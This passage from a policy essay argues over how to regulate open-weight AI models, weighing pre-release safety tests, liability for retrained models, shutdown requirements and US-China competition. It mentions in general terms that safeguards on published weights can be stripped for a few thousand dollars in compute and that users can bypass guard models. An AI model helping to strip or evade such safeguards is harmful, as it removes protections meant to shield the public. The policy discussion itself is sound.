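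But developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. The House Homeland Security Committee says of Zhipu's model that "safeguards can be stripped away for a few thousand dollars in compute". If users find a way around A's guard model, A can fix it the same day and close their accounts, but C can't do either for copies people have already downloaded. The bill's sponsors make a broader case for checks before release. In the announcement by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use".

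The reply is strong for models that would be dangerous without safeguards and weak for the rest. A regulator could tell them apart by having experts try to remove an open-weight model's protections, testing the result, and blocking the model only if the result is too dangerous. C would get no credit for a guard model that its users can leave out. It would have to weaken the dangerous abilities in the model itself, as Moonshot did with hacking before it released Kimi's weights (Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's frankness about this unusual). Weakening those abilities may cost C more than a guard model costs A, but both would have to reach the same level of safety.

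Liability could be divided the same way. C would be liable for harm that such a test should have revealed, and anyone who deliberately retrained the model would be liable for the dangers they added. Victims would often be unable to find that person or collect any money, so the public would still bear some of the risk. Lawmakers have already made similar concessions. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this requirement.

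If the United States ended open release at home, it would continue elsewhere, and American businesses that want a model they can download and adapt would have only foreign ones. Partly for this reason, the House committees want an American open-weight initiative, and Congress took up a bill in September to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Helping American developers publish models makes sense when those models pass the test without safeguards. If a model were so dangerous that a single stolen or published copy could cause a catastrophe, cheaper American alternatives and duties on hosts would fail, and the United States would need China to restrain Chinese developers.
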